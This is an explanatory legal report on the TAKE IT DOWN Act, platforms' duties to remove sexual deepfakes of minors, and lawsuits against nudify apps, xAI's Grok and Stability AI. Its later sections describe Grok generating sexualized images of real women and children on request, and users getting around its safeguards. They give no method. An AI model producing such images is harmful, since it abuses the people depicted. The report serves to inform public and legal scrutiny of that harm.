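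This law sets no deadline for removal, although a company that knowingly leaves child pornography online risks prosecution. The duty begins however a company learns of the images, even through an anonymous tip, and it applies to email providers. But the law covers only images that appear to meet the federal definition, so a fake image that shows only nudity may fall outside it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers such images but requires a signed removal request.

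When a parent asks a platform to remove a picture that is apparent child pornography, the platform must take it off public view, report it to NCMEC and keep a secure copy for the police. Moderators have no time to study how the federal circuits interpret "lascivious", so a cautious company will report any sexual image of a child.

The two laws also differ on searching, which could matter in criminal trials. The older law expressly leaves companies free not to look for CSAM. Courts have relied on that freedom when admitting evidence from company scans, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its agents, not by private firms acting on their own. Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, argued in *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), on the blog Techdirt, that the FTC had undermined this arrangement through a settlement with Aylo, which runs Pornhub. If the government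 makes a company search, a defendant can claim that the company acted as the government's agent and had no warrant.

The duty to look for copies raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a network checks its users' private messages against the hash of a reported fake and finds a match, which the police use to charge the account's owner. The owner's lawyer could argue that Congress ordered the search. Prosecutors could reply that the search revealed only a file someone had already identified as unlawful. That is a good reply, and another reason for platforms to keep the search narrow.

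### NCMEC's hash service

NCMEC runs a free service that is also called Take It Down. It opened in February 2023, more than two years before the Act, with money from Meta. It is for people whose sexual images show them under 18, and it accepts AI-generated images. The user picks a file on a phone or computer, and the service computes a hash on that device without uploading the picture. NCMEC adds the hash to a list for participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and Pornhub, which scan their public or unencrypted services for matches. The FTC's guide asks covered platforms to contribute hashes to the list.

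The service has two advantages over a request under the Act. Users can stay anonymous, whereas a request must include a name and contact details, and Congress did not forbid platforms from sharing these with the person who posted the picture. A request also works only after publication, but a hash can block an upload before anyone sees it.

But companies join voluntarily, so the list has no effect on sites that haven't joined. When the service opened, the Associated Press reported that cropping a picture or adding an emoji makes it a new image that needs its own hash. The user also needs the file, which a girl who has only heard about a fake on other people's phones doesn't have. She shouldn't ask friends to send it to her, since they could be distributing child pornography. A request under the Act is more practical for her because it needs only a link.

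A British helpline runs StopNCII, a similar service for pictures of adults. It also shares the "fingerprint (not the image)", according to the FTC's advice to victims.

### One picture in three places

A mother learns that a fake nude of her 14-year-old daughter is circulating in a public post on a large social network, a group chat on a messaging app, and a small discussion forum. She writes down the address of each post and the names of the accounts. She doesn't take screenshots of the picture, because a copy may itself be child pornography.

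At 8:30 p.m. she finds the network's removal form, signs it, pastes in the link and adds her phone number. The network now has until 8:30 p.m. on Wednesday, and weekends and holidays do not extend the deadline. If she forgets to sign, or names an account with hundreds of posts without linking to the post, the network can treat the request as invalid and the deadline does not apply. The FTC tells platforms to explain why they have not removed something, but Congress did not require them to.

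At 9 she turns to the group chat. Neither she nor her daughter belongs to it, so a friend's son gives her the name of the chat, the sender and the time of the message. If the company stores readable messages, it can find and delete the picture. The company could argue that a message to thirty people is not "published", since neither Section 3 nor the criminal provisions define the word. The FTC wrote its guide on the assumption that messages count.

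If the chat uses end-to-end encryption, only the members' own devices can read its messages, so the company has no readable copy of the picture and cannot search for others. The friend's son can usually report the message from inside the chat, which sends the company a readable version, and the company can close the sender's account. It may be unable to delete the picture from the other members' phones. Whatever the app, the Act does not cover copies that members have saved to their photo albums, and only the police, a court or the members' parents can do much about them.

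At 9:30 she looks at the forum and finds no form or contact address. Covered platforms have had to offer a removal process since May 19, so the forum already appears to be breaking the law. She can complain without waiting two days. According to its consumer advice, the FTC accepts reports about a missing or broken process and lets a parent file one when the picture shows a child. Before bed, she reports the picture to the police and the CyberTipline.

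By noon on Tuesday the network has deleted the post and several exact reposts that its software found, but it has missed a cropped copy with a caption written across it. Unless the network chooses to match similar images, the mother has to find that copy and send a second request, which starts a new 48-hour deadline. That afternoon a boy sends the picture directly from his phone to a friend's, and someone else emails it, and neither transfer goes through a covered platform.

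If a platform does not answer a removal request, the person who made it can file a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). One report can cover up to five images if they are all on the same platform. The FTC will not remove the images itself, and the Take It Down Act does not give victims a right to sue the platform.

The forum's operator is anonymous and outside the United States. The FTC's powers extend to foreign conduct that causes foreseeable injury to Americans, but collecting a penalty abroad is harder. She can ask the forum's hosting company to act and ask search engines to drop the page from their results. The Justice Department could also seize the forum's address if an American registry controls it, but the department is unlikely to give one picture on a small forum the same attention as the celebrity deepfake sites it seized in June 2026.

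The Act gives the mother a strong way to get the public post removed, and a fast one compared with the nine months in Elliston Berry's case. It helps her much less with the group chat and the forum. Pupils share many of these pictures in chats, so the Act probably works least well where classmates are most likely to see them.

### Enforcement so far

The week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to fifteen companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Discord, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of their obligations. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* is nearly identical to the guide for businesses. Telegram, where the South Korean groups traded fakes of pupils, was not among the fifteen, but the Act also covers companies that did not get a letter.

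The letters may have a legal purpose beyond publicity. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation, but to win these penalties it must show that the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was prohibited. A company that had received the chairman's letter would struggle to claim it didn't know. Neither the Act nor the guidance explains how to count violations. If each ignored request is one violation, the maximum penalty for ignoring a hundred would be about $5.3 million. That amount would be trivial for Meta but ruinous for a small forum, though judges must consider a company's ability to pay when they set these penalties.

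On May 19 the FTC (2026) opened its complaint website and said in a blog post that it was "actively monitoring compliance, investigating violations". The next day its staff wrote to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. In its announcement, the FTC said the companies appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. In the letter, the staff were more cautious, referring to "potential violations" without making a formal finding. They asked each company to get in touch within 48 hours.

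Some nudify apps may not be covered platforms. An app that keeps a public gallery of its users' results clearly makes nonconsensual images available. But Section 3 applies to pictures "published on the covered platform", and an app that returns a fake only to the person who asked for it has arguably published nothing. The girl in the picture would also have no way of knowing that the app had made it. A removal form is useful for a gallery but does very little about an app whose whole purpose is making the picture. The FTC did not name the 12 companies, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of app they run.

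Since May the FTC has mostly published advice. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a September alert, explains what to do if the images are still up after 48 hours. The agency also scheduled a December session for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). By early December it appeared not to have announced any lawsuit, settlement or penalty under Section 3, or the number of complaints it had received. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so some may be under way.

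The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which lobbied for the Act, is more enthusiastic. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), it answers "YES!" to its own question about whether anyone is enforcing the law, citing the letters, the complaint website, the two domain seizures and the Strahler conviction. The seizures and the conviction came under the Act's criminal provisions, which the Justice Department enforces. The letters may well have led companies to build removal forms, but that would be easier to judge if the FTC published how many requests platforms receive and how long they take to handle them. The Act does not require platforms to report either figure.

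### The objections

The Act had very little opposition in Congress. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and more than 100 organizations, including Microsoft, endorsed it, according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. Most of the criticism has come from civil liberties groups and concerns the removal duty more than the criminal provisions.

#### False requests

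Copyright law has had a removal system since 1998, with two safeguards that Section 3 lacks. If a platform removes a user's post, the user can send a counter-notice, and the platform must then restore the post unless the copyright owner sues. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a claim can also be liable for damages. Even so, a 2016 study by Jennifer Urban and colleagues found that nearly a third of a large sample of copyright requests were questionable. Critics expect people to use the new Act against pictures they merely dislike, including lawful adult pornography and news photographs.

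A counter-notice would work badly for the victims in school cases. A boy who had posted a fake could demand its return, and the girl would have to file a lawsuit to keep it offline. Penalizing people who knowingly send false requests is easier to defend. It would place little burden on honest victims, although some frightened teenagers might hesitate to sign a form under threat of a penalty. California chose a middle course in a 2024 law on sexual deepfakes, which requires social media companies to hide a reported picture from public view while they decide whether to remove it. The National Law Review notes that the Act does not displace state removal laws, so state rules like this can operate alongside the federal one.

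#### Removing too much

Platforms are protected from lawsuits when they remove a picture in good faith, but not when they leave one up. With a 48-hour limit and thousands of requests, the safe choice is to delete. Technology & Marketing Law Blog raises "serious First Amendment and due process concerns" and says Congress held almost no public debate. The lack of an exception for images of public concern is a defect. In 2016 Facebook deleted, and then restored, the 1972 photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Under Section 3 only the woman in it, or someone with her authority, could demand its removal, but a platform would have only two days to check who is asking.

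Defenders can point out that the Act punishes only a "failure to reasonably comply", so a company that refuses an obviously false request has a defense. The objection that the Act causes over-removal is weak for sexual fakes of children, because such images have almost no value as speech and wrongly deleting one does little harm compared with leaving it up. The objection mainly concerns adults, and Congress could have addressed much of it by setting a separate, stricter rule for images of children.

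#### Encryption

Groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fear that the Act will push messaging services to weaken encryption or scan messages on users' phones. Congress exempted email but not encrypted chat, and the FTC's guide lists messaging services as covered without explaining what an encrypted one should do. An encrypted service's best defense is that the Act requires only "reasonable" efforts to remove "known" copies, and the service doesn't know of copies it cannot read. The duty to remove the reported picture has no such limit, so the company would have to rely on the general standard of reasonable compliance. Whether that is enough depends on the FTC, which could remove most of the doubt with brief guidance.

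#### Selective enforcement

In a speech to Congress in March 2025, President Trump said he would use the bill for himself because, he claimed, nobody was treated worse online. Later that month he fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Critics concluded that the agency might go after platforms the president dislikes. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group that has campaigned against intimate image abuse for more than a decade, supported making publication a crime but opposed the removal duty. It feared that officials would misuse the duty and that companies on good terms with the administration would feel free to ignore victims. Its opposition carries weight because its members want these images removed. So far the FTC has sent letters to companies on both good and bad terms with the administration, and nobody can assess whether it is choosing targets fairly until it sues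 someone.

#### A challenge in court

No lawsuit against Section 3 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (August 2026) covers the Act and explains that a law can face a First Amendment challenge if it restricts users' speech or platforms' editorial decisions about what to carry. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized those editorial decisions as protected, but it also held that a challenger who wants a whole law struck down must show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the lawful ones. That would be difficult here because the Act's most common targets include real nudes posted in revenge and fakes of classmates.

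The most likely challenger is a small platform that the FTC has fined for keeping up a disputed picture of an adult. The large companies have little reason to sue, since many of them endorsed the Act or already removed such images under their own rules. A ruling in a case about adults could still affect children, because Section 3 applies the same rule to images of both. If a court struck down the whole section, platforms would have no federal deadline for removing even a clear-cut case, such as a fake nude of a 14-year-old.

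### Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia passed general online safety laws before the United States had a removal law, and each gives its regulator a different job.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | A signed request from the person shown, or someone acting for them | The service learns of illegal content from any source | A removal notice from the eSafety Commissioner, usually after a complaint |
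| Time limit | 48 hours | "Swiftly", with no set number of hours in the 2023 law | 24 hours, unless the notice allows longer |
| Who assesses the picture | The platform | The platform | The commissioner |
| Maximum penalty for a company | $53,088 per violation | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | A$825,000 per breach, at 2025 rates |

Britain's Online Safety Act has required services with British users to take down illegal content since March 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, checks whether companies' systems are adequate but doesn't decide complaints about individual pictures. Its codes of practice call on many services to scan for known CSAM with hashes. In 2025 Ofcom used these powers against small file-sharing services that it suspected offenders were using to share CSAM. Two of them introduced perceptual hashing, and several others blocked British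 visitors. Blocking protects people in Britain from seeing the images but leaves the files online, so it does little to help a British child who appears in them.

In February 2026 the British government announced that it would add a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images, aiming for victims to have to report a picture only once. British children, unlike American children, can also submit a picture or a link to Report Remove, which is run by the helpline Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation. The foundation's analysts look at the picture, and if it is illegal they add its hash to a list for companies and ask the host to delete it. NCMEC's hash service never receives the picture, which is better for privacy but means that its staff can't ask the host to delete it on the child's behalf.

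Australia does the most to help individuals. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, which covers altered images, a victim or parent can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, whose office can order the platform, its hosting company or the person who posted the picture to remove it. Staff usually start by contacting the platform with an informal request, and the commissioner has reported that around nine in ten removal efforts succeed. This is the regulator's own figure, and it does not measure how many people saw the picture first or whether copies came back. But American and British authorities publish nothing comparable for intimate images.

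In June 2025 the Australian commissioner said that under-18s had made more reports about digitally altered intimate images in the previous 18 months than in the seven years before that, and that four in five concerned girls. The commissioner's office handles pictures one at a time and may struggle with such growth, whereas the American law requires platforms to handle requests themselves.

The commissioner can also take people to court for ignoring removal notices. Anthony Rotondo posted deepfake pornography of well-known Australian women on a foreign website and ignored a removal notice, and in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500. The court could penalize him because he was within its reach, but foreign companies are harder to control. In 2024 the commissioner ordered X to remove a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church, and X hid it only from users in Australia.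 A judge refused to extend an order to hide it worldwide, reasoning that other countries would probably ignore or disparage such an order, and the commissioner dropped the case. An American regulator would face the same obstacle if it tried to remove a fake nude from a foreign forum.

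## Lawsuits against the makers of the tools

Deleting a fake nude doesn't stop the software that made it from making more. Since 2024, a city, a victim and a large platform have each sued the makers of nudify apps. In 2026, victims and state governments also sued xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The owners of nudify apps are hard to find and harder to bring to court. xAI has a known address and plenty of money, so the suits against it depend more on whether existing law makes a company liable for an image its software produced at a user's request.

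### Nudify apps

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites that had drawn a combined 200 million-plus visits in the first half of that year. He relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a city attorney sue on the public's behalf over unlawful business practices, so no victim had to come forward. By June 2025, according to his office, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, though a site that blocks only California remains available in other states. One company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and leave the business. Several of the other defendants were foreign, and the city had to sue some owners without knowing their names.

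Jane Doe, the New Jersey pupil who says classmates used ClothOff on her photographs, sued in federal court in October 2025 with help from a Yale Law School clinic. She wants the court to order the pictures destroyed and the app shut down. The company behind the app is in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe the people who run it live in Belarus. A court can't rule against a defendant who hasn't been formally served with the lawsuit, and in January 2026 her lawyers were still trying to serve the company. Judges sometimes allow service by email. If nobody then answers, she can win by default. Collecting money in Belarus would be very difficult, but she could show the judgment to the American companies that host the site or process its payments.

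In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, a company behind several nudify apps, in Hong Kong, where the company is based. Suing there avoids much of the trouble that Doe's lawyers have had. Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech had counted more than 8,000 advertisements for the company's apps on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of that year, and Meta said that the company kept getting around its advertising review. Because the suit is about advertising on Meta's platforms, winning it would cut off a large source of customers but would not close the apps or compensate anyone whose picture was put through them.

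### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

From December 2024, paying users of X, the social network that xAI owns, could tag Grok's account under a post and ask it to edit the picture, and Grok would post the result publicly in reply. X opened image generation to all its users a year later, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Around the end of December 2025, large numbers of people began asking for sexualized versions of photographs of women and, in some cases, children. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, drew attention to the feature by posting a picture of himself in a bikini.

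On January 8 xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers. On January 14 X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain opened an investigation, and on January 23, 35 state attorneys general wrote to the company demanding that it prevent such images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February. The company became SpaceXAI in July and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

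Nearly every lawsuit and news report cites the same estimate, that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualized images appearing to show children in eleven days. The estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8, as Silverman (2026) explains in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. From that sample, they estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualized, including the 23,000 that appeared to show children.

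The estimate of 23,000 is therefore extrapolated from roughly 100 pictures in the sample. Even if the researchers judged every picture correctly, sampling error could put the true number anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500. They had to judge age by appearance, and they didn't look at the original photographs or users' requests, so they could not tell whether a picture was already sexualized before Grok edited it. Belanger (2026), in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, warned that the estimate might be inflated. But the figure leaves out images that people made in Grok's separate app and website and never posted on X.

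"Sexualized" is also a wider category than CSAM and includes pictures of a child in a bikini. The estimate is good evidence that Grok was producing sexualized pictures of children at a rate its owner should have noticed. It does not show how many of them a court would call child pornography, and each plaintiff still has to prove what was done to her own photograph. Oregon also relies on the finding that nearly 30% of the children's images, or about 30 pictures, were still on X a week or more later.

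### The minors' class action

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in the federal court for northern California on March 16, 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a man who was friendly with one of them took pictures from social media, a yearbook and their own messages, turned them into sexual images and videos, and traded these online. The plaintiffs allege that he did the same to 18 other people. Police have arrested him.

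He had not used Grok or X. The plaintiffs say, citing police, that he used another company's app, which sent its requests to xAI's model under a license. This makes their case harder, because they must first prove which model made the pictures. In July, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), their lawyers amended the complaint to say that the app relied on image tools from Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion models, and added it as a defendant. An app can use more than one model, but xAI will ask the plaintiffs to show that its model made at least one of the images.

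Two plaintiffs who joined in July have a more direct case against xAI. Jane Doe 4, now in her twenties, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph of her taken when she was about 11. He died soon after police charged him. Jane Doe 5 alleges that a classmate's adult relative used Grok on a picture from her eighth-grade graduation. The suit now proposes two nationwide classes, according to Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms that brought it. One class is for people whose childhood pictures were processed by Grok, and the other is for those whose pictures were processed by apps built on Stability AI's models.

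#### Federal damages for child victims

The first three of the thirteen claims in Martin, Chalos, Sugar and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) rest on 18 U.S.C. 2255, often called Masha's Law. It lets anyone who, as a minor, suffered personal injury from certain federal child exploitation crimes sue for either actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus lawyers' fees. The girls whose stock photographs Dean Boland altered for his court exhibits won $150,000 each under this law. The plaintiffs accuse xAI of three such crimes: producing altered child pornography in order to distribute it, distributing it, and possessing it on its servers. They ask for $150,000 "per violation", although their own summary of the law gives the amount as $150,000 per victim. For a class of a thousand people, even the per-victim amount would total $150 million.

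The weak point in these claims is knowledge. All three crimes require a defendant to act knowingly, and the Supreme Court held in 1994, in a case about a neighboring statute, that this means knowing that the material is sexually explicit and shows a minor. Nobody at xAI looked at a picture before Grok returned it. The plaintiffs answer that the company knew its model could make such images and that some users would ask for them. A jury might well find that reckless, but knowing that a product will sometimes produce child pornography is different from knowing that a particular file is child pornography. Jane Doe 4 may have better evidence, since xAI sent NCMEC a tip in February about a request her stepfather had made. If Grok went on making pictures of her for him after that, it would be harder for xAI to say that it didn't know. (The plaintiffs also allege that the tip lacked what the police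 needed to find him.)

Each picture must also meet the federal definition of child pornography. Most of Jane Doe 4's images should meet it easily. A fake that shows only nudity is less certain to qualify, and the person it depicts may fall outside the class for that reason.

#### Trafficking

The fourth claim is that xAI knowingly profited from taking part in a sex-trafficking venture. Federal law lets victims sue a business that does so, and minors need not prove force. Trafficking involves a "commercial sex act", which the statute defines as a sex act for which someone gives or receives something of value. The plaintiffs treat the making and trading of the images as that act. The men did receive something of value, other pictures, but no girl took part in a sex act, and a judge may think the claim stretches the statute too far. Lawyers still have good reason to try it, because Congress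 created an exception for trafficking in 2018 when it amended Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. The claim could survive even if Section 230 defeats the others.

#### Defective design

A company that sells a product with a dangerous design can be liable for the injuries it causes even if it took care. The plaintiffs say Grok's design was defective because xAI could have used precautions they call standard in the industry: removing sexual material from the training data, checking requests, checking pictures before returning them, and paying outsiders to test the safeguards before release. The girls never used Grok, but in California this kind of liability extends to bystanders.

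xAI could argue that Grok is a service and not a product, or that the men misused it. Courts are becoming less receptive to the argument about services. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims go ahead against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot. The defense of misuse has the problem that xAI marketed Grok's "spicy" mode. It is difficult to advertise sexual images as a feature and then call a request for them misuse, although the company can fairly say that it never advertised sexual images of children.

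#### Negligence

Several other claims allege carelessness, which requires the plaintiffs to show that xAI fell short of what a reasonable developer would have done. Other companies' conduct is therefore important evidence. In its announcement of the original suit, Lieff Cabraser claimed that every other major AI company had adopted the standard precautions. xAI did differ from its competitors, but by less than the law firm suggests. Michigan Public reported that Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users put real people in bikinis. Both companies now refuse such requests, and their images carried digital watermarks when xAI's did not.

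The plaintiffs can make only limited use of the changes that xAI made in January. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the earlier design was defective or careless. But if xAI argues that better safeguards weren't feasible, the plaintiffs can use the changes to rebut that argument.

#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. The claim is attractive here because a judge can order a defendant to end the nuisance. Annika Martin, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told NPR that her clients want guardrails to keep the same harm from reaching "an entire generation of children". Courts have disagreed on whether a lawful product can be a nuisance. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the idea to opioid painkillers,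 reasoning that it would make manufacturers liable for almost anything. The plaintiffs could probably get much the same order under California's Unfair Competition Law, which they also invoke.

#### Stability AI

Stability AI releases "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The company usually doesn't see users' requests or hold the resulting images, so the claims about producing, distributing and possessing child pornography fit it badly. The plaintiffs' best argument concerns the models' design. They allege that the company trained early versions on a dataset known to contain CSAM. In 2023, Stanford researchers reported that a public dataset used to train those versions contained links to about 1,000 confirmed abuse images.

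Stability AI filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, and many users disliked the result. The plaintiffs say the company then dropped the stronger restrictions from its next release to win those users back. If they can prove that, they will show that a safer design was possible and that the company gave it up for commercial reasons. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety isn't a priority "categorically wrong" and says it has robust safeguards. It can also argue that app makers altered its models after release, and a manufacturer is often not liable for changes others make to its product.

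### Whose picture is it?

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 so that websites would not be liable for everything their users post. Under the law, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the information, so a service is not protected for content that it helped to create. Section 230 doesn't stop federal criminal prosecutions, so the dispute is about civil suits and state law.

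*Doe v. Twitter* shows how strongly the law protects a company that only hosts content. Two boys had been manipulated into making sexual videos of themselves, which later appeared on Twitter, now X. One of the boys reported the material and gave his age. Twitter replied that it had found no violation of its policies, and the material drew more than 167,000 views before federal agents got it removed, according to *NCOSE Petitions Supreme Court to Review Section 230 Ruling Immunizing Twitter* (2026), from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which represents the boys.

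In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 barred most of the boys' claims, including those for possessing and distributing child pornography and for benefiting from trafficking. It let them pursue claims that Twitter was slow to report the video to NCMEC after learning of it and had made such material too hard to report. Google and TikTok soon argued in another case that the ruling allowed only a narrow set of claims, according to MLex's *Google, TikTok say X Corp. decision supports dismissing US product-liability case* (2025). In February 2026 the boys' lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

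The Tennessee teenagers are suing in the same circuit, and their first four claims are nearly the same as the ones the boys lost. Unless the Supreme Court changes the rule, the judge will have to follow *Doe v. Twitter* if the pictures are the users' content, but that ruling doesn't block these claims if the pictures are partly xAI's own content.

The plaintiffs argue that Grok made the pictures, because the user supplied only an ordinary photograph and a request, and everything unlawful in the result came from the model. They say the files "only became unlawful content" after xAI's software altered them on xAI's servers. This argument fits a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision about a roommate-matching site, which held that a service loses its Section 230 immunity when it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. The two members of Congress who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris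 Cox, have said that it does not cover the output of generative AI. Courts don't have to follow what legislators say decades later, but these statements make it harder to argue that Congress wanted to give AI companies this immunity.

xAI's best answer is that Grok is a tool that follows instructions. The user chose the child and asked for the sexual element, and the same Ninth Circuit decision protects services that give everyone neutral tools. Nobody would say that a company that makes photo-editing software creates its customers' pictures. That comparison breaks down over who does the work. Someone using ordinary editing software has to find or draw the body, while Grok invents it and fills in every detail the user didn't mention. An editing program also can't decide whether to carry out a request, and xAI says that its own system checks every one.

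The closest ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), involved advertising. Investors who had lost money to fraudulent Facebook ads said that Meta's AI had helped to write them, and a federal judge in northern California rejected Meta's Section 230 defense. The judge reasoned that text or images chosen entirely by the algorithm could be Meta's own creation, according to the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, who call the conclusion unprecedented but think the judge could have reached the same result on another ground. The case ended in June, when the court dismissed it because federal securities law displaced the claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. Another judge had accepted Meta's defense in a similar case, *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs complained about how Meta's algorithms spread the ads.

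*Bouck* helps the teenagers less than it first seems to. The ruling was about material that the advertiser had not explicitly asked for, whereas a man who asks Grok to undress a girl has asked for exactly the part that is illegal. The plaintiffs can reply that he asked only for a kind of picture, and that Grok produced the actual one. That is the better argument, because federal law punishes a particular visual depiction and not the idea of one. On that argument, both the user and Grok's maker could be responsible.

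Liability may differ between generating, posting and reposting a picture. Generating it looks like xAI's own act. The company's position is probably weakest when Grok's account posted the picture on X, because that account is the company's own. If other users then saved and reposted the picture, X was hosting their content and is probably protected under *Doe v. Twitter*. Plaintiffs whose pictures spread through reposts may therefore recover for the making of an image but not for much of its circulation.

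As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided the question in a case about Grok's images. In *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, Swift (2026) doubted in January that the scandal would force an answer, though he expected one eventually. The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds that courts are keeping Section 230's protection strong for third-party content but are letting claims about AI proceed under ordinary negligence and product liability rules. That pattern favors the teenagers' claims about design.

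### Suing the user, and suing over training

On July 14, the day the teenagers' lawyers filed their amended complaint, xAI sued one of its own users in a Texas federal court. The man had been arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he got around Grok's safeguards and broke its terms of service. It is seeking damages and an order barring him from its services. In *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over what the company's own system produced.

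xAI relies on a clause in its terms that makes users cover the company's losses from their misconduct, and wants him to pay what his victims' lawsuits cost it, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, thinks it strange to sue someone for a use that the tool allowed and that Musk had joked about. The clause is a contract between xAI and the user, so it can't reduce what either of them owes a victim. A man facing prison is also unlikely to be able to pay. The suit is more useful as a public argument that responsibility lies with users. In it, xAI says that it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, which led to at least 244 arrests.

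In late August a woman whose childhood abuse was filmed, and whose pictures have circulated online for more than twenty years, filed a class action alleging that xAI trained Grok on real abuse images, including hers, and that Grok then generated new ones in her likeness. She wants the court to order the company to destroy all the CSAM it allegedly generated, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). She also claims that xAI feeds Grok's output back into its training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

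Section 230 should be less of an obstacle for her, since a company chooses its own training data. Her problem is proving her claim, because only xAI knows what is in the data. She needs a judge to let the case reach discovery, when the company must hand over records. Even if her pictures are in the data, she would have to show that xAI knew it, or rely on a claim that requires only carelessness. A model can also produce a picture resembling her without having been trained on pictures of her abuse.

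### Oregon and Virginia

The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia filed separate, similar suits on November 23, 2026. Oregon is suing xAI, X and SpaceX in state court under its consumer protection law, the Unlawful Trade Practices Act. It accuses them of misrepresenting how safe Grok was, hiding known risks and acting unconscionably. In the Oregon Department of Justice's announcement, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, Duncan (2026) accuses the companies of promoting their products as safe while failing to prevent sexualized images, including CSAM. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026) reports the allegation that SpaceX profited from the feature that generated the images.

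This approach avoids several of the teenagers' problems. Oregon doesn't have to match a picture to a model or prove that anyone knew what a particular file showed. Section 230 also gives the companies little protection for their own promises, such as X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation. The rise in CyberTipline reports by xAI and X, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January, is weaker evidence, because such counts also rise when a company looks harder. The state also cites tests showing that Grok could still make sexualized images after the January changes, which bear more directly on whether later assurances were true.

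In its reply, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that the people who tried to make it had deliberately broken its terms and worked to get around its safeguards. When some of them succeeded, it said, it "acted promptly to tighten its protections". It now screens every request before generating an image and checks every result afterward. The reply responds to the charge that the company did nothing, but it doesn't address the consumer protection claims, which allege that the company told customers Grok was safe before those protections were in place.

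### Rulings so far

Judges have mostly ruled on where the cases should be heard and who may sue anonymously. X's terms require users to sue in northern Texas. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that this was "a form of judge shopping". The clause matters most in suits by people with X accounts. A child whose photograph someone else uploaded never agreed to the terms, so xAI will find it much harder to hold her to them.

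| Case | What it concerns | Latest reported ruling or step |
|---|---|---|
| Minors' class action, northern California | Images of five people as minors, made with xAI's or Stability AI's models | Plaintiffs amended the complaint on July 14; no ruling on the merits reported |
| Adults' class action, northern California | Altered images of four people, including images of one plaintiff as a minor | Judge let them stay anonymous on July 30 and refused in late September to pause the case or move it to Texas |
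| Ashley St. Clair's suit, New York | Sexualized images of an adult, some showing her as a teenager | Judge refused in July to halt its transfer to Texas |
| xAI's suit against St. Clair, Texas | Whether suing in New York broke the terms | xAI asked the court to keep the case going |
| Survivor's class action, northern California | Training data | Filed in August |
| Oregon and Virginia | Consumer protection | Filed November 23 |

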